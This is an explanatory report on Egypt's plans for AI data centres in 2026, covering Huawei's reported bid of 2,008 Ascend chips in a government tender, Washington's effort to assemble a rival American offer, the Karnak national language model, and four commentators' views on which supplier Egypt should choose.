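# Egypt's AI data-centre plans and the choice between Huawei Ascend and American chips (2026)

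## What Egypt is building and why

Egypt plans to build large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), some for its own ministries and some to sell computing abroad. It makes no AI processors, so it must import them. The two main sources are Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that designs the Ascend AI chips, and American firms, mainly Nvidia. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid in an Egyptian government tender for such data centres, and that the US State Department was trying to put together a rival offer.

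Besides that tender, private companies are investing in their own data centres, some of them with Nvidia technology. Ministers have also announced a further series of very large centres, but these are still only plans and may be years away from having any chips installed.

### Basic terms

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are both accelerators. Training uses accelerators and a large body of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or read a medical scan. Training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, so engineers link them with fast connections into a cluster that works on one job. Inference needs fewer at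 a time, because a copy of a mid-sized model fits on one or a few accelerators, and the operator adds copies as the number of users grows.

A data centre's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can supply to its computers, in megawatts (MW). A server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerator chips, a 2022 model, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so one megawatt can run roughly 100 such servers, or 800 chips.

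Sovereign AI means AI computing that a state can run and govern under its own law. Sellers often use the phrase more narrowly, for a data centre that keeps the customer's data inside the country, whoever owns the machines. Egyptian usage is also loose. In September 2026 the communications minister, Raafat Hendy, attended the launch of a data centre that El Dostor's *وزير الاتصالات يكشف خطة مصر لتعزيز السيادة الرقمية ومراكز البيانات* (2026) describes as the country's largest "sovereign" one, although it is a private venture of Vodafone, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric.

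### The national strategy and the 7.7% target

The Egyptian government sets out its aims most fully in the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, whose second edition covers 2025 to 2030. The government wants Egypt to lead Africa and the Arab region in AI, with a national language model as the base, 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies. In the government's own preliminary scoring of AI capacity, Egypt received 43.6 points out of 100, below all six countries chosen for comparison: Turkey (45.2), Brazil (47.2), the United Arab Emirates (56.9), Saudi Arabia (63.6), South Korea (86.1) and China (89.1).

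The strategy's best-known goal is 7.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030, but officials disagree on whether this is the share of AI or of the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector. The Egyptian government describes it as the ICT sector's share in the summary and list of goals, but as AI's contribution in a chart of targets near the end. Amr Talaat, then communications minister, also presented it as AI's share, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025). Egypt's contact point for the OECD later described it as the ICT sector's share in a database entry, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

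A footnote in the strategy leads to the source of the number, PwC's press release *AI to contribute $320 billion USD to Middle East GDP by 2030* (2018). PwC estimated that AI would contribute 7.7% of Egypt's GDP in 2030, compared with 12.4% in Saudi Arabia and almost 14% in the Emirates. The figure therefore refers to AI's contribution, and attributing it to ICT is most likely a drafting error that later writers copied.

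PwC's estimate is also a poor guide to how many data centres Egypt needs, because it covers gains across the whole economy. In PwC's global analysis, about half the gains came from higher labour productivity and the rest from extra consumer demand for products that AI improves. If a textile mill used rented software to cut its waste, the gain would count towards the total wherever the software ran. The estimate also dates from 2018, before the language models that now drive demand for accelerators.

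On computing itself the strategy is more concrete. The state's main achievement under the first edition was a high-performance computer with 68 GPUs, about as many as eight or nine of the servers described above would hold. For the second edition the Egyptian government laid down a sequence:

- survey ministries and industries, and write a five-year report on computing needs;
- design a national data centre;
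- negotiate partnerships with hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run cloud computing worldwide;
- assess hardware needs each year, negotiate with at least two manufacturers and sign long-term contracts.

The last step matters for the later contest over chips because the plan assumed competing suppliers from the start, although two American manufacturers would satisfy it as well as one American and one Chinese. The government also committed to keeping data inside Egypt, which creates demand for local machines that might not exist if the choice between them and foreign clouds were purely commercial.

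### Karnak, the national language model

The communications ministry launched Karnak, the language model that the strategy called for, on 11 February 2026. ITIDA's *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), a release from the state's IT industry agency, describes it as the highest-ranking Arabic model in two size classes, 30 to 40 billion and 70 to 80 billion parameters. The ministry presented several applications alongside it, including a tutor for secondary schools and an assistant that explains regulations to citizens and small businesses. A public chatbot, Karnak Chat, followed as a pilot. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM*, the ministry links the model to digital sovereignty because applications can run on it inside local data centres.

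The ministry's Applied Innovation Center built Karnak from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a freely downloadable model by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Karnak's model card. The engineers added layers, which raised the model from about 30 to about 40 billion parameters. They also changed the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, so that it breaks Arabic words into fewer fragments. Then they continued the training on filtered text and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers.

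Adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train a new one, which suits a country with few accelerators. In a September speech reported by El Dostor, Hendy said that Egyptian developers had built Karnak and similar applications within the limits of the computing available locally, and that a bigger data centre would let them do more.

The ministry holds Karnak's finished parameters and publishes them under a permissive licence, so no foreign company can switch the model off. But a much better successor would probably need either a new release from Alibaba or another outside developer, or far more computing power than Egypt has had. Karnak's Chinese base does not tie Egypt to Chinese chips, since Qwen models also run on Nvidia hardware. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud* reports that the ministry has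 discussed connecting Karnak to Microsoft's cloud.

One copy of the model fits on one or two current accelerators, since its 40 billion parameters take up about 80 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision of two bytes each. A service for millions of schoolchildren and civil servants would need many copies running at once. How large a cluster Egypt can use therefore depends heavily on how many people use Karnak and similar applications, or on whether Egyptian developers start training their own models instead of adapting existing ones.

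### Data centres before the tender

The state opened its first national data centre in April 2024. Ahram Online's *Egypt to establish three state-owned data centres to advance digital transformation* describes three facilities that host government applications and manage data across ministries. The headline presents them as planned, but the cabinet's spokesman called them fully operational. Such hosting runs mostly on general-purpose processors, so these centres are not evidence that the state has a stock of AI accelerators.

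Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled operator, owns the Regional Data Hub in Cairo, which rents space and power to customers. Its first phase opened in 2021 with about 2.5 MW and filled within a year, according to the law firm Covington, which advised a buyer. This is evidence of real demand for hosting in Cairo, though on a small scale and not specifically for AI. Even if used entirely for accelerators, the first phase could power only about 2,000 H100-type chips. Plans for a second phase of about 4.6 MW received a design certificate in November 2024. Telecom Egypt's board has given preliminary approval to an offer for 75% to 80% of the business from Helios Investment Partners, an investment firm focused on Africa. The offer values the whole hub at $230 million, or up to $260 million if it meets certain targets.

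Before the government opened the tender in which Huawei bid, the company already had staff, customers and running machines in Egypt. It had sold network equipment to Egyptian telephone companies for about two decades, and in May 2024 it opened a cloud region in Cairo, a set of data centres from which customers rent computing over the internet. The cloud region is Huawei's own commercial service, separate from anything the state would buy under the tender.

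Private Egyptian investors have also been applying for licences. On 15 June 2026 the National Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (NTRA) signed one with Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure, part of a large construction group. The company will invest about $400 million in a first phase, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam*. We Are Tech Africa's *Egypt Bets on Data Centers and AI to Drive Digital Economy Growth* reported that this was the regulator's tenth data-centre licence in two years and that the intended customers include government agencies and banks.

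The company Heka Data (also spelled Heca) has a less advanced proposal. In June it agreed with the state electricity transmission company to study the power needs of a data centre. In September it brought a group of American developers to the ministry to discuss a larger AI hub. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026) presents the meeting as exploratory.

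| Project | Owner | Known size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government data centres | Egyptian state | Three facilities | Running |
| Regional Data Hub, first phase | Telecom Egypt | About 2.5 MW | Running |
| Regional Data Hub, second phase | Telecom Egypt | About 4.6 MW | Design certified in 2024 |
| Cairo cloud region | Huawei | – | Running |
| Hassan Allam data centre | Private | About $400 million, first phase | Licensed |
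| AI data centres under the government tender | Egyptian state | 2,008 Ascend chips in Huawei's bid | Bid reported |
| Africa Data Centres Egypt | Vodafone, Cassava, Elsewedy | – | Announced |
| Heka Data hub | Private, with US developers | – | Under discussion |
| "Mega" data centres | – | Five to seven sites | Announced |

### The data-centre strategy and the plan for large centres

The last row of the table comes from a second strategy, for data centres and cloud computing, that several ministries worked on during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Egyptian Government announced National Strategy for Data Centres and Cloud Computing* (2026) lists it as under deliberation from 18 June, when the ministers of electricity, communications and investment met. Work had started earlier, and two of the three ministers had met on 26 March in response to presidential directives, according to Egyptian Gazette's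 *Egypt moves to accelerate data centre investment, development* (2026). In May Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly reviewed the preparations and linked any new data centres to the supply of electricity, as Arab Finance reported. The June meeting added a map of sites to show to investors and a joint working group to finish the text, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt to draft national data centre strategy*.

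The strategy was still a draft as of 7 September. In the speech that El Dostor covered, Hendy said it includes an estimate of how much storage and computing the state and the economy will need, incentives for Egyptian and foreign investors, a review of the rules, and training for the people who build and run the centres. He called digital sovereignty a central theme, by which he meant national infrastructure that hosts vital data and applications securely and in line with Egyptian law.

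In October he announced that Egypt would build five to seven "mega" data centres within four to five years, with several serving international markets by 2030 while construction continued on the others, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt targets up to 7 mega data centres in 5-year technology push*. *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that exporting computing services is a purpose of the plan.

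"Mega" has no fixed meaning in the industry. Seven centres the size of the Regional Data Hub's first phase would total 17.5 MW, while seven of 100 MW each would total 700 MW and need far more electricity and chips. Hendy also gave the figure of seven only weeks after he had listed estimating national needs as one of the tasks of an unfinished strategy. It is safer to treat the plan as an ambition than as a set of firm orders.

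### Submarine cables and the demand for computing

The export plan depends largely on Egypt's location. Most data traffic between Europe and Asia travels through submarine cables that land on Egypt's Mediterranean and Red Sea coasts, and fibre across the country connects the two. Telecom Egypt earns money from carrying this traffic across the country. Officials cite Egypt's position between Africa, Europe and Asia as a reason to put data centres there, an argument We Are Tech Africa also reported.

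The cables do make an Egyptian data centre easy to reach. A signal takes roughly 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through fibre and back. A chatbot takes far longer to write its answer, so a customer in southern Europe or the Gulf would hardly notice the delay from using a data centre near Cairo.

A video call between Frankfurt and Mumbai can cross Egypt by cable without any computer there processing its content. Demand for accelerators comes from organisations that want to train or run models, and they consider the price of electricity, the quality of the chips, the law and the reliability of the operator. Good cables also let an Egyptian bank rent accelerators in Marseille or Dubai. Distance matters even less for training, because a developer can send the data once and wait weeks for the result.

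The safest early demand therefore comes from the Egyptian government, because ministries that must keep their data in Egypt cannot switch to a cheaper foreign cloud the way foreign customers can.

### Who decides

President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi sets the direction through directives, and the prime minister coordinates the ministries that carry them out. The communications ministry has the largest role. It drafts the data-centre strategy with the electricity and investment ministries, and the Applied Innovation Center, which built Karnak, is part of the ministry. The communications minister also chairs the board of the NTRA, which licenses private data centres. The state chooses the chips for its own data centres, while private licence holders choose theirs within the limits of what they can finance and import.

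The armed forces take part in the discussions. CairoScene's *President El-Sisi Directs Expansion of 5G, AI & Data Centres* reports that Major General Hany Mahmoud Mansour, director of the army's Signal Corps, attended El-Sisi's September 2026 meeting with Madbouly and Hendy to review cloud computing, AI and large data centres. El-Sisi also asked for risk to be less concentrated in the telecommunications network. A fire in Cairo's Ramses exchange had exposed that weakness in July 2025, when it cut telephone and internet services.

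Mansour's presence is evidence that the military has a say in planning, but not evidence that it would run its own work on the machines in the tender. Telecommunications law defines a clearer role for the security services. Article 64 of the Telecommunication Regulation Law of 2003 requires licensed operators to install, at their own expense, the equipment and software that the armed forces and national security bodies need to exercise their legal powers on the networks.

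## The Huawei bid and Washington's response

Bloomberg reported on the tender on 26 August 2026. Huawei had offered to build AI data centres for military, surveillance and other public uses. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah carried a long Arabic version, *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026). The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* gives a detailed account in English.

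### What Huawei offered

The largest part of the offer is a cloud for training AI models, with 1,408 chips from the Ascend 950 series, the most advanced that Huawei proposed to export. Another 600 chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, would run finished models in two inference clusters. The Next Web identifies the 950-series chip as the 950DT.

About 70% of the chips would therefore go to training, a high share for a government that has so far adapted an existing model instead of training its own. Egypt could change the balance later, because chips that train models can also run them.

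The 2,008 chips would be about 30 times the 68 GPUs in the state's high-performance computer, although this comparison ignores differences in chip speed. The 600 inference chips alone could hold roughly 300 to 600 copies of Karnak, at one or two chips per copy. The order is still small by international standards. Bloomberg estimated that 2,008 950DT chips would be as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors, and the total would be lower if Huawei used the 910B for inference.

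Huawei's documents set out a 12-month plan for building the infrastructure. The Next Web does not give a start date or mention whether Huawei would construct new buildings or use existing ones. New buildings would make the plan less realistic, since each needs its own grid connection and cooling. If the Ascend servers draw about as much power per chip as Nvidia H100 servers, the whole order needs about 2.5 MW, roughly the size of the first phase of Telecom Egypt's Regional Data Hub. An existing data centre with spare capacity could take an order of that size.

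Huawei made the offer with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company, and the two would work together on the applications. Their presentation to the Egyptian government is 102 pages long.

Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) describes the hardware less accurately. It refers to a single large data centre and describes the 600 chips as a system to "control AI models as they are developed". Those chips are for inference, not for controlling development.

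### Huawei's earlier attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad

Huawei had been trying to export Ascend chips for more than a year. In 2025 it offered potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand 910B chips at most, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, but no deal followed at the time. It had a better chip, the 910C, but made too few to offer any abroad. Unlike those earlier offers, the Egyptian one includes Huawei's top chips.

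In April 2026 the company had also held a meeting in Egypt on AI data centres and published a reference design for North Africa, a template that engineers can adapt for a particular site. Arab Finance's report on the event, *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026), is based on a company press release. Government officials attended the wider congress, but there is no evidence that they discussed the tender.

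The date of Huawei's bid is not public. Huawei must have made the bid before 26 August, because American officials had learned of it and contacted companies by then. Thompson (2026), in an analysis on the news site ScheerPost, places the bid in August, but that is when Bloomberg reported it.

### How good the evidence is

Mackenzie Hawkins wrote the Bloomberg story, with contributions from Gao Yuan and Matt Day. Hawkins relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and on documents Bloomberg reviewed. Huawei declined to comment, iFlytek did not respond, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer questions.

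The documents are good evidence of what Huawei offered, since the chip numbers, the timetable and the content of individual slides are specific. They are much weaker evidence of what Egypt wants, because Egypt may have asked for less than Huawei proposed, or for something else. The published accounts draw on Huawei's proposal and do not quote the government's specification. The Next Web also gives no price and does not name the ministry or agency that issued the tender.

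The foreign ministry's silence means little, because the communications ministry leads on data centres. Bloomberg's description of military uses is the most direct sign so far that the armed forces might use these particular machines, but it is based on a seller's offer, not an Egyptian decision.

Dozens of outlets reported the figure of 2,008 chips within days, but they were repeating Bloomberg, so their coverage does not independently confirm it. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, attributes the news to "a tender document in Cairo", which suggests an Egyptian official record. But Bloomberg described its sources only as people and documents.

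### The American counter-offer

After the Trump administration learned of Huawei's pitch, the State Department contacted several companies, including Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Microsoft, to discuss an American consortium that would bid against Huawei. Bloomberg learned this from people who asked for anonymity because the talks were confidential.

Nvidia and AMD are competing designers of accelerators, while Microsoft runs data centres and rents computing to customers. A consortium could use chips from Nvidia, AMD or both and have Microsoft operate the machines, but no such arrangement has become public. None of the three companies has confirmed that it agreed to take part. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and AMD did not respond to Bloomberg.

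A State Department spokesperson said on the record that Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which the United States was discussing American AI technology, and that Washington was ready to work with other countries in ways that respect their sovereignty. The spokesperson thus confirmed talks with Egypt on AI in general, but not a bid or a consortium. The department also pointed to an American programme for promoting AI exports, which had produced no deals in more than a year. The department would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt.

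Huawei's offer includes a chip count, a timetable and a partner for applications, while the American side has published no equivalent. Bloomberg could not establish which applications an American offer would cover, or whether Washington would restrict certain uses. It was also unclear whether American officials had warned Cairo about the legal risks of using Huawei's chips. Shipments of American AI chips to Egypt have needed Washington's approval since 2023.

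No American terms have been published, yet later commentary often treats the American offer as if it existed. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, wrote that Washington "responded with a rival offer" but gave no contents or date for it. A post by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, introduces Egypt as the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but later describes the American counter-offer as outreach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. The later description fits the evidence. The post also claims that neither bidder would restrict how Egypt uses the technology, but nothing supports this on the American side.

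Bloomberg's own headline, as reproduced in AInauten's *Huawei AI Data Center Bid in Egypt Spurs US to Mull Counter*, was more cautious, saying only that the United States was considering a response. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed a competing American bid. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* described the United States as exploring a package.

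The State Department called companies before Huawei's bid became public, since Bloomberg described the calls in the same story that revealed the bid. American officials were therefore reacting to the pitch itself, not to press coverage. theCUBE Research gives the opposite order, saying that American engagement increased only after the bid became public.

### What the bid would test

Much of the coverage uses the word "test", which does not necessarily mean that Egypt is already trying out Huawei's chips. The web link to Bloomberg's story, which Adeli includes, contains the words "Ascend chips test US tech diplomacy", which refer to a test of American diplomacy. In a subheading, Al-Eqtisadiah describes Egypt as testing global demand for Huawei's chips, meaning that a sale would show whether foreign governments want to buy them.

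Al-Eqtisadiah adds that the outcome of the contest will test the chips' capabilities, American chip diplomacy and Egypt's ability to balance two technology systems that are growing apart. A signed contract would show that a foreign government is willing to buy Ascend chips. Only deliveries would show whether Huawei can make enough of them for export, and Egyptian engineers would need to use them for some time to learn whether they work well for Egypt's purposes.

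A hardware trial would be much more limited. Huawei might lend the communications ministry one or two Ascend servers, and engineers at the Applied Innovation Center could run Karnak on them, measure how many answers they produce per second and note which parts of the software fail. Coverage of the tender, including reports in The Next Web, Channel Insider and Al-Eqtisadiah, contains no public evidence that Egypt has run such a trial. A private trial is possible, since sellers of large computer systems often lend equipment to prospective buyers.

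Huawei has already built computing facilities for the Egyptian state. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN credits Huawei and the construction company PowerChina with building the government's data and cloud computing centre. The Palestinian site Shfa republished the CGTN item in June 2026 under the headline *بطاقة تعاون صيني مصري جديدة: أول مركز بيانات حكومي مصري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which calls the facility the first Egyptian government data centre for AI. The item does not name any chip, so it is not good evidence that the centre runs Ascend chips. Bloomberg also reported in August that a completed Egyptian sale might be the first known export of Ascend accelerators, so any already in the government centre would have been exported without being noticed.

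### The state of the tender in December 2026

Neither Egypt nor the United States had announced a result by mid-September, when coverage of the tender thinned out. Accounts from the first weeks agree on this but differ in how they describe the American side.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Egypt's decision | American offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | The Next Web | No stated preference, no decision date | Approach to companies, no confirmed members |
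| 27 August | Channel Insider | No winner announced | No confirmed bid |
| Late August | MEA Tech Watch | No confirmed acceptance or award | Under exploration |
| Early September | theCUBE Research | Still to come | Outreach to companies |
| 8 September | Thompson | Not yet announced | Approach to companies |
| 13 September | Lee | No award mentioned | "Rival offer", no details |

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, his first trip to Egypt in a decade according to Fortune (2026), but the visit did not bring an announcement on the tender. Just before he arrived, Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* described Egypt as still considering Huawei's proposal. While Xi was in the region, the Egyptian daily Youm7 published *مراكز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعى.. لماذا تتنافس أمريكا والصين على السوق المصرية؟* (2026), an article on why America and China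 are competing for the Egyptian market.

Two other projects made news in September. Neither is the result of the government's tender, though Lee's headline about a big technology deal going to Washington could give that impression of one of them. Lee describes a $1 billion, 200 MW data centre built on Nvidia technology. This matches the private venture Africa Data Centres Egypt, which will use Nvidia GPUs, according to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. The owners' choice of Nvidia does not bind the government, whose tender could still go to Huawei.

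Lee also mentions that Hendy met a group of American data-centre developers after Xi had left. This was the exploratory meeting with Heka Data, which Telecompaper also covered in *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. Reports of both this meeting and the State Department's plan use the word "consortium", but no evidence connects the meeting to the plan.

As of 6 December 2026, the tender appeared to have no publicly known outcome. English-language news searches that day found no report of an award, a withdrawal, a delay or an American submission. A less thorough search of Arabic news also found nothing newer, but it could have missed a brief notice in the Egyptian press.

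The lack of news is only weak evidence that Egypt has not decided. Governments do not always publish contracts for military and surveillance systems, and the foreign ministry had already declined to answer questions about this one. Officials may be waiting for an American offer, or using the possibility of one to get better terms from Huawei. Without a published closing date, it is impossible to tell whether the tender would still accept a late American bid.

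An announcement by Egypt might not be final. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system on Huawei chips, similar in scale to the Egyptian proposal, but distanced itself from the project after the White House raised concerns. If Egypt had signed with Huawei in early December 2026 and the 12 months ran from that date, the data centres would be ready in December 2027 at the earliest.

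## Four views of which supplier Egypt should choose

Commentators on the tender take four broad positions. Some think the case for Huawei is stronger, and others the case for American chips. A third group expects or advises Egypt to use both. A fourth thinks that before the government picks a supplier, it should settle who controls the system and what the government may lawfully do with it.

Few of these people directly advise Egypt on which supplier to choose. Most explain why an offer would appeal to Cairo, or describe how Egypt usually deals with large powers. Their positions also overlap. Mohamed Azzam, a technology specialist on the board of the International Association for Management of Technology, told Alhurra that Nvidia's chips are more powerful and Huawei's are cheaper, but he recommended neither.

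### The case for Huawei

Adeli, who writes a newsletter on American policy in the Middle East, points out that Egypt can train engineers and support start-ups but will depend on foreign cloud companies until it has advanced machines of its own. Huawei has offered such machines, with a chip count and a 12-month timetable, while Washington has so far offered only talks. Adeli concludes that Huawei would build faster than any American competitor and probably more cheaply, though the claim about price is a guess because neither side has published its prices. Adeli explains the appeal of Huawei's offer without recommending it, warning that a country can depend for years on whichever company builds its national system.

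Weaker chips matter less for modest workloads. Azzam called the 2,008 processors a first step that could support medium-sized government and business applications, although some American and European sites have tens of thousands. He also said in BBC Arabic's *لماذا تتنافس الولايات المتحدة والصين على مركز للذكاء الاصطناعي في مصر؟* (2026), an explainer that the Jordanian site Khaberni republished, that the operator of such a centre can keep adding processors as demand grows. On this reasoning, Egypt could start with services like Karnak and buy more chips once people use those services.

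Huawei also ships its own chips from China, so it does not have to wait for the American export licence that Nvidia and AMD need for Egypt. Azzam thinks this may make Huawei's processors easier to obtain, and expects American restrictions to push other developing countries towards whatever chips they can buy, even if they are slower. But the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using some Ascend chips could still violate its export controls.

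Huawei's long presence in Egypt gives it another advantage, because a company with engineers in Cairo can repair a failed server sooner than one that has to build a local team. Huawei opened its Cairo cloud region and announced plans to invest $300 million in the country over five years. In September 2024 Egypt and China announced five technology agreements, which covered training, a larger Huawei operation in Egypt, research in chip design, an open-source Arabic language model and an investment fund of up to $300 million. These were plans, and the announcements do not show how much of the money has been spent.

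The political part of the case is that China asks for less in return. Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa and Mohamed Ibrahim Hafez argued this in a South China Morning Post article, which Asia Global Institute's *Why Egypt is welcoming China with open arms instead of the US* (2025) summarises. In their view, Beijing provides money, engineering skill and the ability to finish projects, respects Egypt's autonomy and imposes no conditions. They were writing about Chinese projects in general, including electric vehicles and infrastructure, more than a year before Huawei's bid became public.

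"No conditions" is too strong if it means politics plays no part. Around Xi's visit in September, El-Sisi restated Egypt's support for China's claim to Taiwan, as Fortune reported. *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026) describes an exchange in the closing communiqué, in which Egypt renewed its commitment to the One China principle and China recognised Egypt's rights to Nile water. But Egypt had long held that position on Taiwan, so it gave up little, and there is no sign that either government connected the exchange to the tender.

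In statements reported around the visit, officials in both countries praised closer technical cooperation but did not endorse the bid. Xi wrote in an Egyptian state newspaper that the two countries should "expand the scope of pragmatic collaboration". He and El-Sisi then agreed to expand cooperation on AI and technology, according to Lee. Earlier in the year, Moustafa (2026) presented 70 years of diplomatic ties as an opening for digital projects. The article, *Anniversary with Egypt opens door for digital cooperation*, appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

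Writers who look beyond Egypt also see practical appeal in Chinese technology. CNN's John Liu suggests in *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (Egypt Independent, 2026) that many countries may find China's pitch more compelling than America's. Munga (2026) finds in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose between AI models based on affordability, access and the freedom to decide for themselves. This finding supports the case for Huawei only indirectly, since Chinese models, like Karnak, do not need Chinese chips.

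### The case for American chips

The official American case is a short statement the State Department gave to Bloomberg. The spokesperson offered cooperation that respects other countries' sovereignty and said that American AI "benefits the world", as The Next Web reported. The spokesperson did not compare American chips with Huawei's, so the detailed arguments for buying American come from people outside the government.

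The simplest argument for Nvidia is quality. Azzam told Alhurra that Nvidia's processors offer more computing power and better-established software. The software matters because developers usually program an accelerator through tools supplied by the chip's designer, CUDA at Nvidia and CANN at Huawei. Far more engineers have worked with CUDA and far more existing code runs on it, so a ministry that bought Nvidia machines could hire from a larger pool and reuse more code.

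The analysis on theCUBE Research argues that the main advantage of choosing American technology is that the decision is easier to undo. Its author, who signs only as Amit, works for Agentcy Labs, which sells "sovereignty assessments" to organisations making such purchases and so gains if governments worry about dependence. Amit rejects the usual claim that American technology makes a country more sovereign, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad, and Washington can revoke an export licence.

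Amit's first main reason is that American restrictions appear in public rules and licences, which a buyer can read, negotiate over or challenge, whereas a Chinese company's duties to China's intelligence services would not appear in the contract. The second is that Egypt could run freely downloadable models on American hardware and keep them if it later changed supplier.

The advantage is real but limited. A customer can move software written for Nvidia chips fairly easily to another data centre that has them, but moving it to another designer's chips takes much more work. Azzam warned that Egypt could become as dependent on a Western supplier as on Huawei. Washington can also change its mind about a licence, and Egypt would have no say.

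The United States has its own reason to want Egypt to buy American chips. The wider American argument is that the country whose technology the most partners adopt will win the AI race, so each government that buys from Huawei counts as a loss. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes Washington and large American companies as trying to force other countries into a binary choice.

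This explains why Washington would make an offer, but Egypt has a reason to accept only if Washington is willing to give something in return for another partner. Amit and Adeli both cite the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati AI company G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American conditions on staff. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a group of countries that can buy advanced chips with fewer licences. Adeli calls this approach "negotiated inclusion", and Amit advises other governments not to align without getting something in exchange. Egypt may get less, because the Emirates can also offer American companies far larger orders and investments.

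Lee's further argument for American suppliers is the size of their business in the region. Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture by the facial-recognition company SenseTime. American companies are working there on a much larger scale. The comparison is uneven because the terms of many Chinese deals are secret. It is also weak evidence of how American companies would treat Egypt, which they have not traditionally seen as a market, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

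Even supporters of the American option need an actual offer. Amit thinks Egypt should demand written financing terms, a named operator, an electricity plan and a timetable from the American consortium, and should not treat it as a viable bidder if it cannot match Huawei's 12 months.

### The case for using both

Egypt has avoided exclusive ties with any large power for years, and several analysts expect it to handle AI the same way. The most detailed account is in a general study of Egyptian diplomacy from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Egypt as a Middle Power* sums up the country's approach as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". Egypt still gives priority to the United States, but over the past decade it has built defence, energy and technology ties with China, Russia and several European countries. It has stayed neutral over the war in Ukraine and kept out of disputes between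 the United States and China.

The author explains this mainly by Egypt's need for money. El-Sisi's government relies on large construction projects to sustain the economy and its own legitimacy, and on outside finance to pay for them. More partners mean more possible loans, grants and investment. The author calls this "geopolitical rent", income that a state earns from its location and its usefulness to others. Egypt earns such income from its control of the Suez Canal and its role in regional peace talks.

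Hamzawy, who directs the Middle East programme at the Carnegie Endowment, reached a similar judgement after Xi's visit. The two governments signed 25 agreements, but he does not expect Egypt to become China's main ally in the Middle East, as it once was the Soviet Union's. Cairo is diversifying in military and technology matters, he writes, "without binding itself to a patron superpower". A few days before the visit, Egyptian pilots flying Western-made aircraft had trained with Chinese fighter jets. The journalist Angie Omar also describes Egypt's long effort to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing, in a Carnegie article which Egypt Window republished in Arabic as *في سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي.. القاهرة توازن بين الصين والولايات المتحدة* (2026).

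These accounts describe what Egypt does, and Hamzawy does not mention Huawei's bid or advise Egypt on chips. The Belfer Center's author calls the diplomacy successful because it has brought in steady outside support, which does not show whether a government can run two kinds of accelerator efficiently. The author also finds that major decisions start with the presidency, while ministries mostly carry them out. If so, the choice of supplier may depend more on El-Sisi's wider dealings with the United States and China than on engineers' comparisons of the hardware.

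When the communications minister, Hendy, met Heka Data and its American partners on 3 September, he said Egypt welcomed international partnerships that would bring the latest data-centre technology into the country, according to Youm7. The same day, the newspaper ran another story in which he spoke of expanding technological cooperation with China.

Amit calls working with several powers a rational strategy and tells governments not to choose a permanent side. Amit suggests buying the parts separately, so that a state can get hardware and hosting from outsiders but keep control of its models, encryption keys and identity systems. Chatham House gives middle powers the more general advice to balance realism with ambition as they try to keep control of their technology. Channel Insider sees a more immediate gain in a second bid, which would give Egypt more leverage. That leverage depends on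 Huawei believing that the Americans might bid, and Egypt would lose much of it once it signed.

Egypt could use both suppliers in at least two ways. The government could buy from Huawei while private companies such as Africa Data Centres Egypt use Nvidia, which requires no change to the tender. Or the government could divide the tender. Huawei's proposal already separates the training cloud from the two inference clusters, so in principle different companies could supply them. This would be harder to run, because engineers would have to maintain two sets of software and spare parts for only about 2,000 chips, and models trained on one system would need adapting and testing before they ran on the other.

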